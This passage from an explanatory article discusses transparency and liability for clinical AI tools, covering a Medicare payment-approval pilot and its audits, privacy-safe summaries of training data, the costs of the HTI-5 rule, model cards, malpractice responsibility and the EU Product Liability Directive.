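When disclosure is confidential, the people using a system may never learn what the auditor found. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve payment for treatment. In the first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors without announcing it. The public learned of this only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84%, reversing more than half of the cases the AI hadn't approved. The pilot concerns payment rather than bedside advice, but it shows that audits protect users only if someone tells them the results.

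Patient privacy is a good reason not to publish training records. Even without names, an unusual combination of age, diagnosis and dates can identify someone. Summaries carry less risk. A count of 2,000 patients with both septic shock and heart failure would identify nobody. A count of three might, but the developer could report "fewer than ten", which would be enough to warn the clinician.

Cost is a more serious objection for small developers, who must produce the same documents as large ones. The US government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but this figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. Commenters warned that deregulation would shift work from developers to hospitals, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC replied that customers probably already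 pay for the removed functions and might now see them priced separately. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in innovation rather than lower their prices.

A standard card can reduce the total work of disclosure. If 200 hospitals each negotiate their own disclosures, the developer may have to answer similar questions 200 times, and a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get any answers. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require developers to disclose them again with every model update.

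### Who is responsible for the decision?

American courts generally judge malpractice by whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same circumstances. Whether the clinician followed the software's advice does not in itself determine negligence. The device exemption reinforces this because it presupposes that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation.

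Suppose the invented patient's doctor withholds fluid on the system's advice and the patient dies. If the heart failure diagnosis was ten years old and the chart contained a recent normal heart scan, a court could reasonably ask why the doctor missed the scan. If the model had learned from hardly any patients with both conditions and the developer had told nobody, the doctor could not have discovered the problem. Blaming the doctor for that gap would be unfair, but the doctor would still need clinical evidence to justify withholding fluid.

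The safest course for clinicians is therefore to follow a recommendation only when they can defend it on medical grounds without the software, and to record those grounds. This protects patients from some bad advice, but it also limits the benefit of good software. If a model found a better treatment for reasons no doctor could see, a cautious doctor would have to reject it. Reliable prospective trials could change this by showing that the system performs well, which would itself be a medical reason to follow its recommendations.

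Hospitals and developers may bear some of the responsibility. A hospital that bought a tool without asking about its training data may find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known about a gap. In many American product liability cases, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. A developer that warned neither would struggle to use that defence, though how far product liability law applies to software is unsettled.

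The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to comply. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. An injured patient's lawyer might therefore obtain details of the training population that the doctor did not have when choosing the treatment.
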